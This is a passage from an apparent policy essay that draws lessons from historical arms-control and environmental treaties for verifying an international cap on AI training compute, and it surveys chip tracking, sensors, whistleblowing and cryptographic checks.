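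As trade rules became more demanding, governments also strengthened the penalties for breaking them. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the accused country could block a ruling against it. The World Trade Organization, which replaced that system in 1995, made approval of retaliation automatic unless every member objected. In 1996, Downs and colleagues took this as evidence that states will not accept demanding rules without protection against cheats. That protection had weakened by the end of 2019, because the United States had blocked so many appointments to the organisation's appeals body that the body could no longer hear cases, and a country that lost a dispute could stall the result by appealing.

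Oil tankers are a more encouraging example. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but actual discharges were three to more than thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks, so that it never mixed with oil. Nearly all shipowners installed the tanks, despite strong financial reasons not to. Inspectors could check for the tanks in port, and port authorities could detain a ship without a certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. A limit on training compute is a little like the old discharge limit, since it restricts something that happens out of sight, while rules about chips are more like the tank requirement.

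The selection problem also affects how to interpret the evidence on treaty size. Downs and colleagues suspect that deep agreements often have few members because governments leave out the states most likely to defect. If so, large treaties look shallow partly because their founders preferred breadth. Downs and colleagues say "we do not know" whether states must choose between depth and breadth.

### Telling a weapon from a tool

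A treaty's depth depends on what governments are willing to give up, but some technologies are also much harder to check than others. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), examine 24 military technologies over 29 episodes, some of them centuries long. They ask how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and what they see is more likely to reveal other secrets when the technology is widely used. This applies Coe and Vaynman's trade-off to particular technologies.

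| | Few uses | Many uses, military or civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles after 1970. Agreements with varied checks. | 16 episodes, including warships and aircraft. Agreements with few or restricted inspections. |
| Military use hard to recognise | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements, with intrusive inspections where needed. | 5 episodes, including cyber weapons and recent drones. Almost no agreements. |

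Vaynman and Volpe call the last group a "dead zone". Their best evidence comes from cases where the technology changed while the negotiators stayed the same. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as its missile force, so the Americans wanted inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, space rockets had become larger and still took off from well-known sites, while the missiles sat in hardened silos. The Americans could now tell them apart by satellite, so they dropped their demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

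In space, by contrast, weapons became harder to identify as the technology developed. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and in the 1960s the Americans were confident they could recognise one that carried a nuclear weapon. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft able to repair a satellite could also wreck it. The Soviets wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon. The Americans denied that it was one but could not find an acceptable way to prove it. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989, although the same two governments signed SALT II in 1979 and a treaty with elaborate inspections in 1987. Even with only two parties, the technology and what inspections would reveal could decide whether an agreement was possible.

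The full set of cases is less convincing than these comparisons. Vaynman and Volpe rated the 29 episodes themselves and counted 23 as strong support for their theory. One of the 23 is motor vehicles, for which they list no agreement and no attempt at one, so the case is weak evidence that talks would have failed. They rate both chemical technology and biological technology since 1953 as hard to recognise, with few military uses and many civilian ones, yet they place only biology in the dead zone. The two ratings alone therefore cannot explain why chemical weapons have an inspectorate and biological weapons do not.

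Recognising a weapon is also easier than measuring it. Vaynman and Volpe use the naval treaties to show that foreign intelligence services could monitor warships without inspections, because warships look so different from cargo ships. But Downs and colleagues cite a historian's finding that the United States missed most of Japan's violations. A spy could see that Japan was building a cruiser without knowing how much it weighed. Similarly, satellite images may show a data centre but not whether a training run there is over the limit.

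Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. They expect military and civilian AI systems to look alike from outside, with any differences hidden in their code. They also expect armies and companies to use AI so widely that inspections would reveal too much sensitive information. This prediction comes from their theory, since AI is not among the 29 episodes. It is a strong argument against a treaty that bans military AI and permits civilian AI. A cap on all large training runs would avoid that distinction, since it would apply to both. However, inspectors would still have to tell training from other uses of the same chips, and the buildings they visited would still contain many secrets.

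Their alternative is to restrict how states use such technologies instead of which ones they possess. Other countries can observe an attack without inspecting anybody's code, though only after the damage is done. Such a restriction might suit a ban on AI cyberattacks against hospitals, but it would be little use against an accident that leaves nobody able to respond.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

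Broad comparisons leave out most of what happened inside any one agreement. The six treaties below differ in membership, inspection, or what happened to violators and outsiders.

| Treaty | Signed | Parties | Routine checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) | 1987 | 2 at first | Each side inspected the other until 2001 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation (NPT) | 1968 | About 190 | International inspectors in states without nuclear weapons |
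| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | Nearly 190 | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | 193 | International inspectors |
| Montreal Protocol | 1987 | 198 | Governments report production and trade |
| Kyoto Protocol | 1997 | About 190 | Experts review national emissions reports |

Five of the six treaties have roughly the same number of parties but very different results, so the number of parties explains little on its own.

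The INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Negotiators based this requirement on things an inspector could count. Under the treaty text (Reagan Library, 1987), the longest stage of a dismantled missile counted as a whole missile. If either side tested a new ground-launched ballistic missile at a banned range, every missile of that type became illegal.

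Earlier Soviet leaders had refused inspectors, but by October 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev's government had agreed in principle to intrusive checks, according to a negotiating history from the Aerospace Corporation (2021). *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (Lifflander, 2012) describes how thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah in June 1988 to watch the gates of a plant that had made Pershing II missiles. They checked every departing vehicle that was long enough to carry one. American inspectors did the same at Votkinsk, near the Urals, where the Soviets had built the banned SS-20. The factory still made a larger, permitted missile with a similar-looking stage, and the Americans worried that an SS-20 might leave inside the larger missile's container.

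Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. In an official history carried by the Federation of American Scientists, a Soviet officer counted 108 American inspections in the first six weeks. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the later limits on short-notice inspections as 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for another five. The inspections revealed more than missiles, and Vaynman and Volpe argue that ending them after a fixed period helped both governments accept that risk.

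The number of parties then grew when the Soviet Union broke up, leaving sites open to inspection in six successor states. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* explains that four of them took an active part in carrying out the treaty, while Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, with one site each, agreed to a smaller role. The treaty easily survived the change, but the new parties had no plans to build the missiles and little reason to cheat.

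From at least 2013, the United States complained that Russia was breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with a cruise missile that Russia insisted was legal. The treaty let either side test sea- or air-launched missiles from a fixed launcher on land. According to Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, Russia used this exception to test the missile at long range, then fired it at a shorter range from a mobile launcher. Coats said the combined tests allowed Russia to develop a banned weapon, although each test could look lawful on its own.

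Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had ended in 2001, but continuing them might not have caught Russia's cruise missile. The inspectors at Votkinsk watched for ballistic missiles, and a different Russian firm had developed the cruise missile. *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) records that both governments suspended the treaty on 2 February 2019 and that it lapsed six months later. Ending the treaty freed the United States to build such missiles too, but left Russia with the ones it had. President Trump had also complained about China, which was never a party and had built a large arsenal of them. The 1987 agreement between the two leading powers of the time looked less attractive once China had caught up.

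Neither the success nor the failure was easy to predict, because a forecaster would have had to foresee Gorbachev's rise to power in 1980 and the end of the Soviet Union in 1987.

### Sites that nobody declared

Governments have changed the form of inspection in larger arms-control treaties rather than simply multiplying the work. If 190 countries all inspected one another, they would have to cover 17,955 pairs. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 verification arrangements in 33 arms-control agreements. In two-party treaties, the parties did the inspecting themselves in 95 per cent of cases. In larger treaties, an international institution did it in 47 per cent. Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight or nine times the rate that inspectors sent by individual states did.

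Under the NPT, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers the treaty recognises have no equivalent duty. Uranium enrichment can supply either a power station or a bomb, so governments knew from the start that they would need inspectors. In 1967 West Germany worried that the Soviets would use inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but it also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states could accept inspections because a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces.

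The Non-Proliferation Treaty's original inspection system mainly checked the material that governments declared, and largely left intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites. Vaynman and Volpe quote a senior American official who argued in 1967 that the treaty needed inspectors because countries could often locate nuclear facilities on their own, but usually could not tell "what goes on in those facilities". Iraq exposed the weakness of this arrangement. It joined the treaty and let the IAEA inspect its declared material, while secretly working on enriching uranium elsewhere, including in other buildings at a site that the inspectors visited. The world learned the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

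The response was unusually severe because Iraq had just lost a war. The Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear programme, and inspectors destroyed or removed what they found. The IAEA also sought wider powers in all countries, and in 1997 it adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take environmental samples to look for traces of nuclear work. More than 140 states have brought such an agreement into force. But each state chooses whether to accept the protocol, so a government with something to hide can refuse, though refusing invites suspicion.

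North Korea showed that a determined state could violate a treaty and build a nuclear bomb if it had not first been defeated in a war. In 1992, inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. It announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, which hurt the country but did not disarm it.

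Nuclear weapons have spread much less than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped, as did American and Soviet pressure on allies, security guarantees and the expense of building a bomb. The treaty's large membership did not prevent enforcement, partly because the strongest states wanted to keep the weapons to themselves. They would have much less reason to enforce a cap on AI that also applied to them.

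### Two conventions, one inspectorate

The chemical and biological weapons conventions come closest to a test of inspection, since both ban a whole class of weapons and nearly every country has joined them. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires countries to declare and destroy their stockpiles, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check. The inspectors also visit private chemical plants, because many chemicals used to make weapons have ordinary uses. Chemical companies took part in the negotiations and pressed for limits that would protect their trade secrets.

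By July 2023, inspectors had confirmed that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Governments had been too optimistic about the schedule, which called for completion by 2007. The record on hidden weapons is worse. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators from the OPCW, the body that oversees the convention, later concluded that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine after the country joined.

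The response split along political lines. In 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites the following year. In 2021, eight years after Syria joined the organisation, the other members suspended its vote. The convention also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice, but no member did so in its first 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say such powers are neglected when the suspect has a powerful protector. Inspection by an international body can make evidence more credible, but states still have to decide whether to act on it.

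The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can consult it or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so it gave up almost nothing by signing. Its officials accepted that they could not verify Soviet compliance, and they thought biological weapons had little military value anyway.

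The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It soon created an organisation called Biopreparat, which worked on weapons under cover of civilian research and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people nearby. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The United States accused them of a violation but could not prove it, and little changed until a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

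In hindsight, the convention's weakness was plain from its text, but few outsiders foresaw cheating on such a scale. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and would expose its biodefence work and its companies' secrets.

Inspectors surely helped with the destruction of chemical stockpiles, but other differences may also explain why the chemical weapons convention worked better than the biological one. Biological weapons programmes are easier to hide, since a small sample can grow into a large stock in ordinary equipment. The chemical convention also opened for signature after the Cold War, when governments were more willing to accept inspectors. Requiring biological inspections in 1972 might have deterred Soviet violations, or it might have led the Soviet Union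 to refuse and prevented any treaty.

### Penalties for staying out

The two environmental treaties separate inspection from enforcement more clearly, because neither relied on foreign inspectors visiting factories. The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments report how much of each chemical their companies make, import and export. Scientists can also check the total independently by measuring these chemicals in the atmosphere.

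The Montreal Protocol required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop exporting to them. A country that stayed out therefore risked losing its customers and its supplies, which is the kind of penalty needed in Barrett's membership model. Developing countries also received extra time and, from 1990, money. Every UN member state eventually joined, and *Lessons for COP30* puts the reduction in ozone-depleting substances at 98 per cent.

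Downs and colleagues were unimpressed by the Montreal Protocol in 1996. They cited economists who thought it mainly wrote down what countries already meant to do, and most of the early cuts in CFCs had come before ratification. That view may well be right about the original target, which was to halve CFC production and use by the end of the century. But the parties then tightened the rules until they required a complete phase-out, helped by companies that found substitutes faster than expected. The original text is therefore a poor guide to how much the treaty eventually required.

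Violations of the Montreal Protocol did occur. When Russia could not meet its deadline in the mid-1990s, the other parties accepted a slower schedule and restricted some of its exports, while international donors paid to close its CFC factories. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, and a year later another team traced much of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. Scientists took years to notice the cheating and locate its source, but the ozone layer could withstand the delay.

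The Kyoto Protocol set limits on greenhouse gases for about forty developed countries and none for developing ones. Expert teams reviewed the countries' emissions reports. The protocol did not restrict trade with countries that stayed out. A member that missed its target in the first period, from 2008 to 2012, was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next one, plus a further 30 per cent. This penalty worked only if the violator accepted a target for the next period. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in 2011 that it would leave the protocol and so avoided the penalty.

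All 36 countries that stayed committed to their Kyoto Protocol targets met them, nine of them by acquiring credits for reductions elsewhere. Yet global carbon dioxide emissions were about 50 percent higher in 2012 than in 1990. Russia and Ukraine met their targets largely because Soviet industry had collapsed before the protocol existed. The protocol illustrates Downs and colleagues' point that high compliance can mean a treaty required little beyond what states would have done anyway.

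The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. This was predictable, because in July 1997, five months before negotiators finished the protocol, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries.

Trade penalties probably explain some of the difference in results between the Montreal and Kyoto protocols, but ozone was also an easier problem. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and substitutes were already being developed. Almost everyone emits carbon dioxide, and cutting it in 1997 meant changing how whole economies produced energy. Nearly every country joined both treaties, but far fewer actors had to change their behaviour to protect the ozone layer. If this comparison is a guide, an AI agreement should work better while a few companies control frontier AI and the chips it needs than after the ability to train dangerous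 models has spread.

### The comparison that history does not offer

Some of these cases can be usefully compared in pairs, but no pair holds the technology and the politics constant while the number of parties changes. The superpowers agreed on missiles but not on anti-satellite weapons. The chemical and biological weapons conventions have similar memberships but different verification rules, and the Montreal and Kyoto protocols have similar memberships but different penalties. To isolate the effect of numbers, a historian would need a case like the INF Treaty but with ten rival missile powers, all equally willing to disarm. The record of violations is also incomplete, because successful cheating does not appear in the archives until someone defects or loses a war.

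Treaties with few parties tend to cover weapons that only a few states could build. Those states had large intelligence services, a lot to lose from war and strong reasons to settle with each other. Treaties with many parties tend to cover things that many countries could make. If large agreements perform worse, the number of signatories may be the cause, or the spread of the technology may have both increased the number of signatories and made the agreements harder to enforce.

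AI is changing faster than the technology in any of these cases. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical convention's 1997 procedures still largely fit because the weapons have changed so little, whereas AI capabilities change on cycles of six to twenty-four months. The IAEA took six years after the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme to adopt the Additional Protocol. If the compute in the largest training runs doubles every six months, it grows about 4,000-fold in six years. An AI treaty might have to let its inspectors revise their methods without asking every member to ratify a new text.

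Private ownership is less new, since chemical companies already admit inspectors and private firms made the CFCs. But those firms were not racing to build the product that the treaty restricted, as AI companies are. AI companies also own the machines and employ most of the people who know how to inspect them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at frontier AI companies. An inspectorate would have to hire from the same small pool of people as the firms it inspected.

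The greatest difference between AI and the weapons covered by past treaties is probably that AI models are easy to copy. Inspectors could watch a crew crush or burn a missile and know that one fewer existed. If a company deletes a trained model in front of them, they can't be sure that no copy survives elsewhere. Chemical weapons pose a milder version of this problem. The recipe for sarin outlives any stockpile, but an attacker still has to make the sarin, whereas a copied model needs only the hardware to run it. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn the goals of AI governance into concrete claims that each side can check. The INF negotiators could define a missile by its longest stage, but nobody has yet agreed on an equally simple object to count for AI, though chips may be the closest candidate.

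## Engineering studies: what inspectors could check

A cap on AI training limits the number of arithmetic operations, which nobody can observe from outside a building. Engineers who study verification therefore start with the chips, which are physical objects made in a small number of factories. Inspectors would have to count the chips, locate them, establish what they computed, and look for undeclared ones. Most of what engineers know about these steps comes from feasibility studies done on paper, and there have been almost no field trials.

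### Counting the chips and locating them

Fewer than twenty facilities fabricate the most advanced AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A registry could therefore cover each chip from the factory to the end of its life. Chips already in use are a bigger problem, because there are millions of them and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of where they are. Owners would have to declare them.

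Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If a fraction $p$ of the registered chips is missing and inspectors look for $k$ of them at random, their chance of discovering that something is wrong is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose 1,600 H100s have disappeared, about enough to reach the draft treaty's ban threshold in a week. If the registry lists 100,000 chips, inspectors need to look for about 190 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of finding that at least one is missing. If it lists 20 million, they need to look for about 37,000. A violation of the same size becomes harder to find as the world's stock of chips grows, even if the number of governments doesn't change.

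Inspectors can also confirm locations in person and leave cameras behind. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable now, but describes it as labour-intensive and says it does not provide continuous monitoring. A chip could instead report its own location by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. But the chip must prove its identity with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from a major state. They estimated that secure on-chip methods were at least two years away.

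*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes simpler checks for exported chips, including video inspections and live walkthroughs in which a remote auditor tells staff where to point the camera. It suggests that export checks could test methods for wider AI agreements. That seems a sensible place to start, since a failure there would do less harm than in a treaty that both sides relied on for their security.

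### Establishing what the chips computed

An inspector in the same room as a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its computations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Training a model and answering a customer's question consist of the same basic arithmetic.

The crudest solution is to switch the chips off. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) requires this when other methods cannot give enough assurance. Inspectors could easily check that the chips are off, but this would also stop the useful services that run on them. Alternatively, inspectors could read the code running on the chips, which requires no new technology but exposes some of the operator's most valuable secrets.

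A less intrusive method is to limit how fast chips can exchange data. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange large amounts of it, while chips that answer customers' questions need to exchange much less. Operators could divide a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones to everything else. Scher and Thiergart think operators could set this up with existing networking equipment in less than a year, with cameras to confirm that nobody rewired it. The limits might obstruct permitted services that handle images or video, and they could stop working if developers learned to train with less communication between chips.

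Another method is to rerun some of the work. The operator keeps a detailed log, and trusted computers rerun random parts of the logged work to see whether the results match. In what researchers call compute accounting, the inspectors then add up the chip-hours they have confirmed and check whether the remainder would be enough for a forbidden training run.

Inspectors with imperfect tools can verify a loose cap on computation much more convincingly than a strict one. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s, and inspectors can account for 95 per cent of the chips' work. The unexplained 5 per cent comes to 5,000 chip-weeks every week, enough for about three runs of $10^{24}$ FLOP. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would take 32 weeks at the same rate of unexplained use.

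Proposals still rely mostly on physical inspection. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and only three include rerunning declared work.

### Looking for undeclared sites

Satellites can photograph a data centre under construction, but the pictures are unlikely to show whether it will contain AI chips, and some data centres look much like other industrial buildings. Scher and Thiergart think a search might find sites with more than 50,000 chips. For smaller sites, they have more confidence in tracking chips from the factory, supported by intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

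Inspectors could check declared data centres very well and still miss cheating at undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere, divides verification into four tasks: confirming that declarations are accurate, that declared work follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no large undeclared data centres. A cheat who understands the system will exploit the task inspectors do worst. If inspectors catch 95 per cent of violations in the first three tasks but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, they have about a 30 per cent chance of catching such a cheat.

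### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and identified six approaches, which they call layers. Each layer could in principle handle all four tasks.

| Layer | How it works | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | The chip runs only approved system software and signs a record of its work | Basic versions exist, but probably could not resist a determined state |
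| Network taps | Devices log a sample of the data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | Needs development, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use or other physical signs, and trusted computers rerun samples of the work | Needs development, with some bench tests in 2026 |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations confidentially, with protection and perhaps rewards | Could start soon |
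| Staff interviews | Inspectors ask employees questions within an agreed scope | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted communications and cyber operations | Already exists |

Built-in features offer the closest view of a chip's work, but they require trust in the chip. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate taps and sensors avoid some of this expense because engineers could fit them to existing chips and design them for security instead of speed. But they observe the chip from outside, so their measurements have larger errors.

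Overlapping layers protect against the failure of any one of them. If three layers each catch 60 per cent of violations and their failures are independent, only about 6 per cent of violations escape all three. This works only if the layers cover the same task. In the example with hidden data centres, a second independent method that finds 30 per cent of them would raise the chance of detection from 30 to 51 per cent, but another check on declared sites would not raise it, however good the check was.

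The technical layers may not fail independently. A government that controls chip production might compromise several at once. Methods that rely on people provide some protection, because whoever does the tampering might talk about it.

A project that involves more people is harder to keep secret, so in this respect larger numbers can help inspectors. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people has a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one does is 94 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for 20 people. The calculation is optimistic, because a government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues also warn that AI could reduce the number of people needed to build a model.

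### Checking a computation without seeing it

The transparency–security trade-off would be much less severe if inspectors could learn only whether an operator had followed a rule. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) explains how cryptography might allow this, drawing on the larger Oxford Martin study by Harack and colleagues.

The operator's equipment first turns each piece of data into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. Even a tiny change in the data produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the data from the fingerprint. The operator gives the fingerprints to the inspectors but keeps the code, data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

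Later, the inspectors choose some fingerprints to check. The operator sends the original material to a data centre that both sides have inspected and guard together. Computers there confirm that the material matches the fingerprints, which prevents the operator from substituting something harmless. They then rerun part of the work, apply an agreed test, such as whether the training run stayed below the cap, and send the inspectors only the result.

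The inspectors may also have secrets to protect. A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon might contain dangerous knowledge, and an operator who saw the questions in advance could prepare the model to pass. The shared data centre would therefore have to protect the inspectors' secrets as well as the operator's.

All of this depends on accurate fingerprints of the data centre's traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Passive splitters copy the light in the cables, so each side can check the other's equipment without trusting a processor the other side supplied. Inspectors could then check a random sample of the traffic. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96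 per cent chance of finding a false one, however much data the site handles.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would be one part of a larger system. It would make the results of a secret training run hard to take out through the cables, but would not directly prevent the run. Repeating an AI computation also does not always produce exactly the same result, which complicates the later checks.

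Simpler versions already work. Some recent Nvidia chips offer confidential computing, which lets several parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the output. The non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a private exchange of this kind. Harack thinks existing confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China.

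The idea also has support in China. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, argues that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. The mathematics supports this, but it is much less certain that the underlying hardware would withstand an attack by a great power.

### What engineers have tested

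Researchers have begun to test the sensor layer on real chips. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A program learned what the current looked like during permitted activity (idling or running a trained model) and then flagged anything that looked different.

The program caught all 188 hidden training episodes in the test, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Its main weakness was the recording that defined normal behaviour. An incomplete recording caused constant alarms, which made the problem obvious, but a corrupt one could make the program miss hidden training without any sign of failure. Inspectors would therefore have to control the first recording as carefully as the later monitoring.

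Kimpson compares this with two other tests from 2026, in which programs learned from labelled examples of training and other work. Gargiulo and Kulp's program identified training with 97 per cent accuracy on kinds of models it had not encountered. Rahman and Tajdari's reached 98 per cent across nine types of chip. Both did much worse against some disguises missing from their examples, and detection fell to 43 per cent in one case. In Gargiulo and Kulp's study, a second test restored detection to at least 98 per cent.

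These results are encouraging for a method that had hardly any experimental evidence behind it, but the test conditions were very different from those in a data centre. Kimpson used a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The test produced one false alarm, which is too few to estimate a rate with any confidence, but at the same rate 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run occupies many chips at once, but they would need a trial on a real cluster to know how well this worked.

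Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recommends combining technical checks with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. Amodo is an engineering firm that works on verification and hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment. Its stake in the technology perhaps makes its advice not to rely on the technology alone more persuasive.

### How soon, and at what cost

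Scher and Thiergart thought governments could probably verify many AI agreements even if they needed to start very soon. Harack and colleagues concluded that rules on data-centre computations were not verifiable yet, but would be after five years of serious effort.

These conclusions differ mainly because they assume different levels of access. Scher and Thiergart allow governments to make up for immature technology by admitting inspectors and, if necessary, letting them read code. Harack and colleagues look for a system that could cover even military and intelligence work without exposing it. Two governments could therefore begin with intrusive inspections if they feared AI enough, but would have to wait for better equipment if they feared each other more.

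Estimates of how long that equipment would take also differ. Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years to develop a secure device that sits beside the chip, and another year to manufacture it and fit it to existing chips. Harack and colleagues think simple off-chip devices might take as little as several months to design, build and deploy. Both groups expect new features inside the chips to take years. Shih and colleagues, writing for the Safe AI Forum in November 2026, divide the options into oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity and call for more research and testing with public authorities and industry.

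The five years in the estimate begin when governments make a serious effort, and there was little sign of one when Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025. They list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one important family of devices, and $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025 for a wider range of hardware. By comparison, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing, which could increase funding.

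None of the three reports gives a reliable price for a complete system. Harack and colleagues say the cost of monitoring data-centre networks at scale remains an open question. A worldwide system could be very expensive even if a prototype were cheap, especially if it required replacing chips. The time estimates are informed guesses, because nobody has built such a system.

### What grows as more actors join

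The amount of hardware to monitor is growing quickly. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) reports that global AI computing power had reached the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by May 2026. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024.

Ownership, however, has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. The number of chips can therefore rise much faster than the number of important owners. But all five companies are American, so their cooperation would do little to reassure the United States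 about China. Epoch AI's data also do not cover every chip.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers train and run their models on chips that belong to someone else. Renting keeps the number of owners small, but an inspector who found a forbidden run would still have to establish whether the cloud provider, its customer or their government was responsible.

The number of developers who could break a cap depends mostly on where negotiators set it. The table assumes that H100s run at full speed for three months and that the five largest owners still hold 71 per cent of the compute.

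| Training cap (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it in three months | Such runs that all other owners' compute could support at once |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ | 120 | 47,000 |
| $10^{25}$ | 1,200 | 4,700 |
| $10^{26}$ | 12,000 | 470 |
| $10^{27}$ | 120,000 | 47 |

The last column is an upper limit, because real training runs are less efficient and nobody could divide the world's chips so neatly. But it shows how much the number of actors depends on the compute threshold. At $10^{27}$ FLOP, inspectors could concentrate on a few dozen very large clusters. At $10^{24}$, they would have to monitor thousands of organisations that might not think of themselves as AI powers.

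The strictest proposals also require more than the six layers can reliably check. Baker and colleagues designed the layers for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for three months could perform about $1.6\times10^{25}$ operations, sixteen times the draft treaty's ban threshold. A run just over that threshold could fall within the margin of error of methods that would easily detect a run a hundred times larger.

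### Why a fixed threshold wears out

Even a well-chosen compute cap gradually becomes less effective as training requires less compute. Suppose a dangerous capability takes $4\times10^{24}$ operations to train today, and that requirement halves every year. A cap of $10^{24}$ operations prevents it now, but in two years developers could reach the same capability without exceeding the cap.

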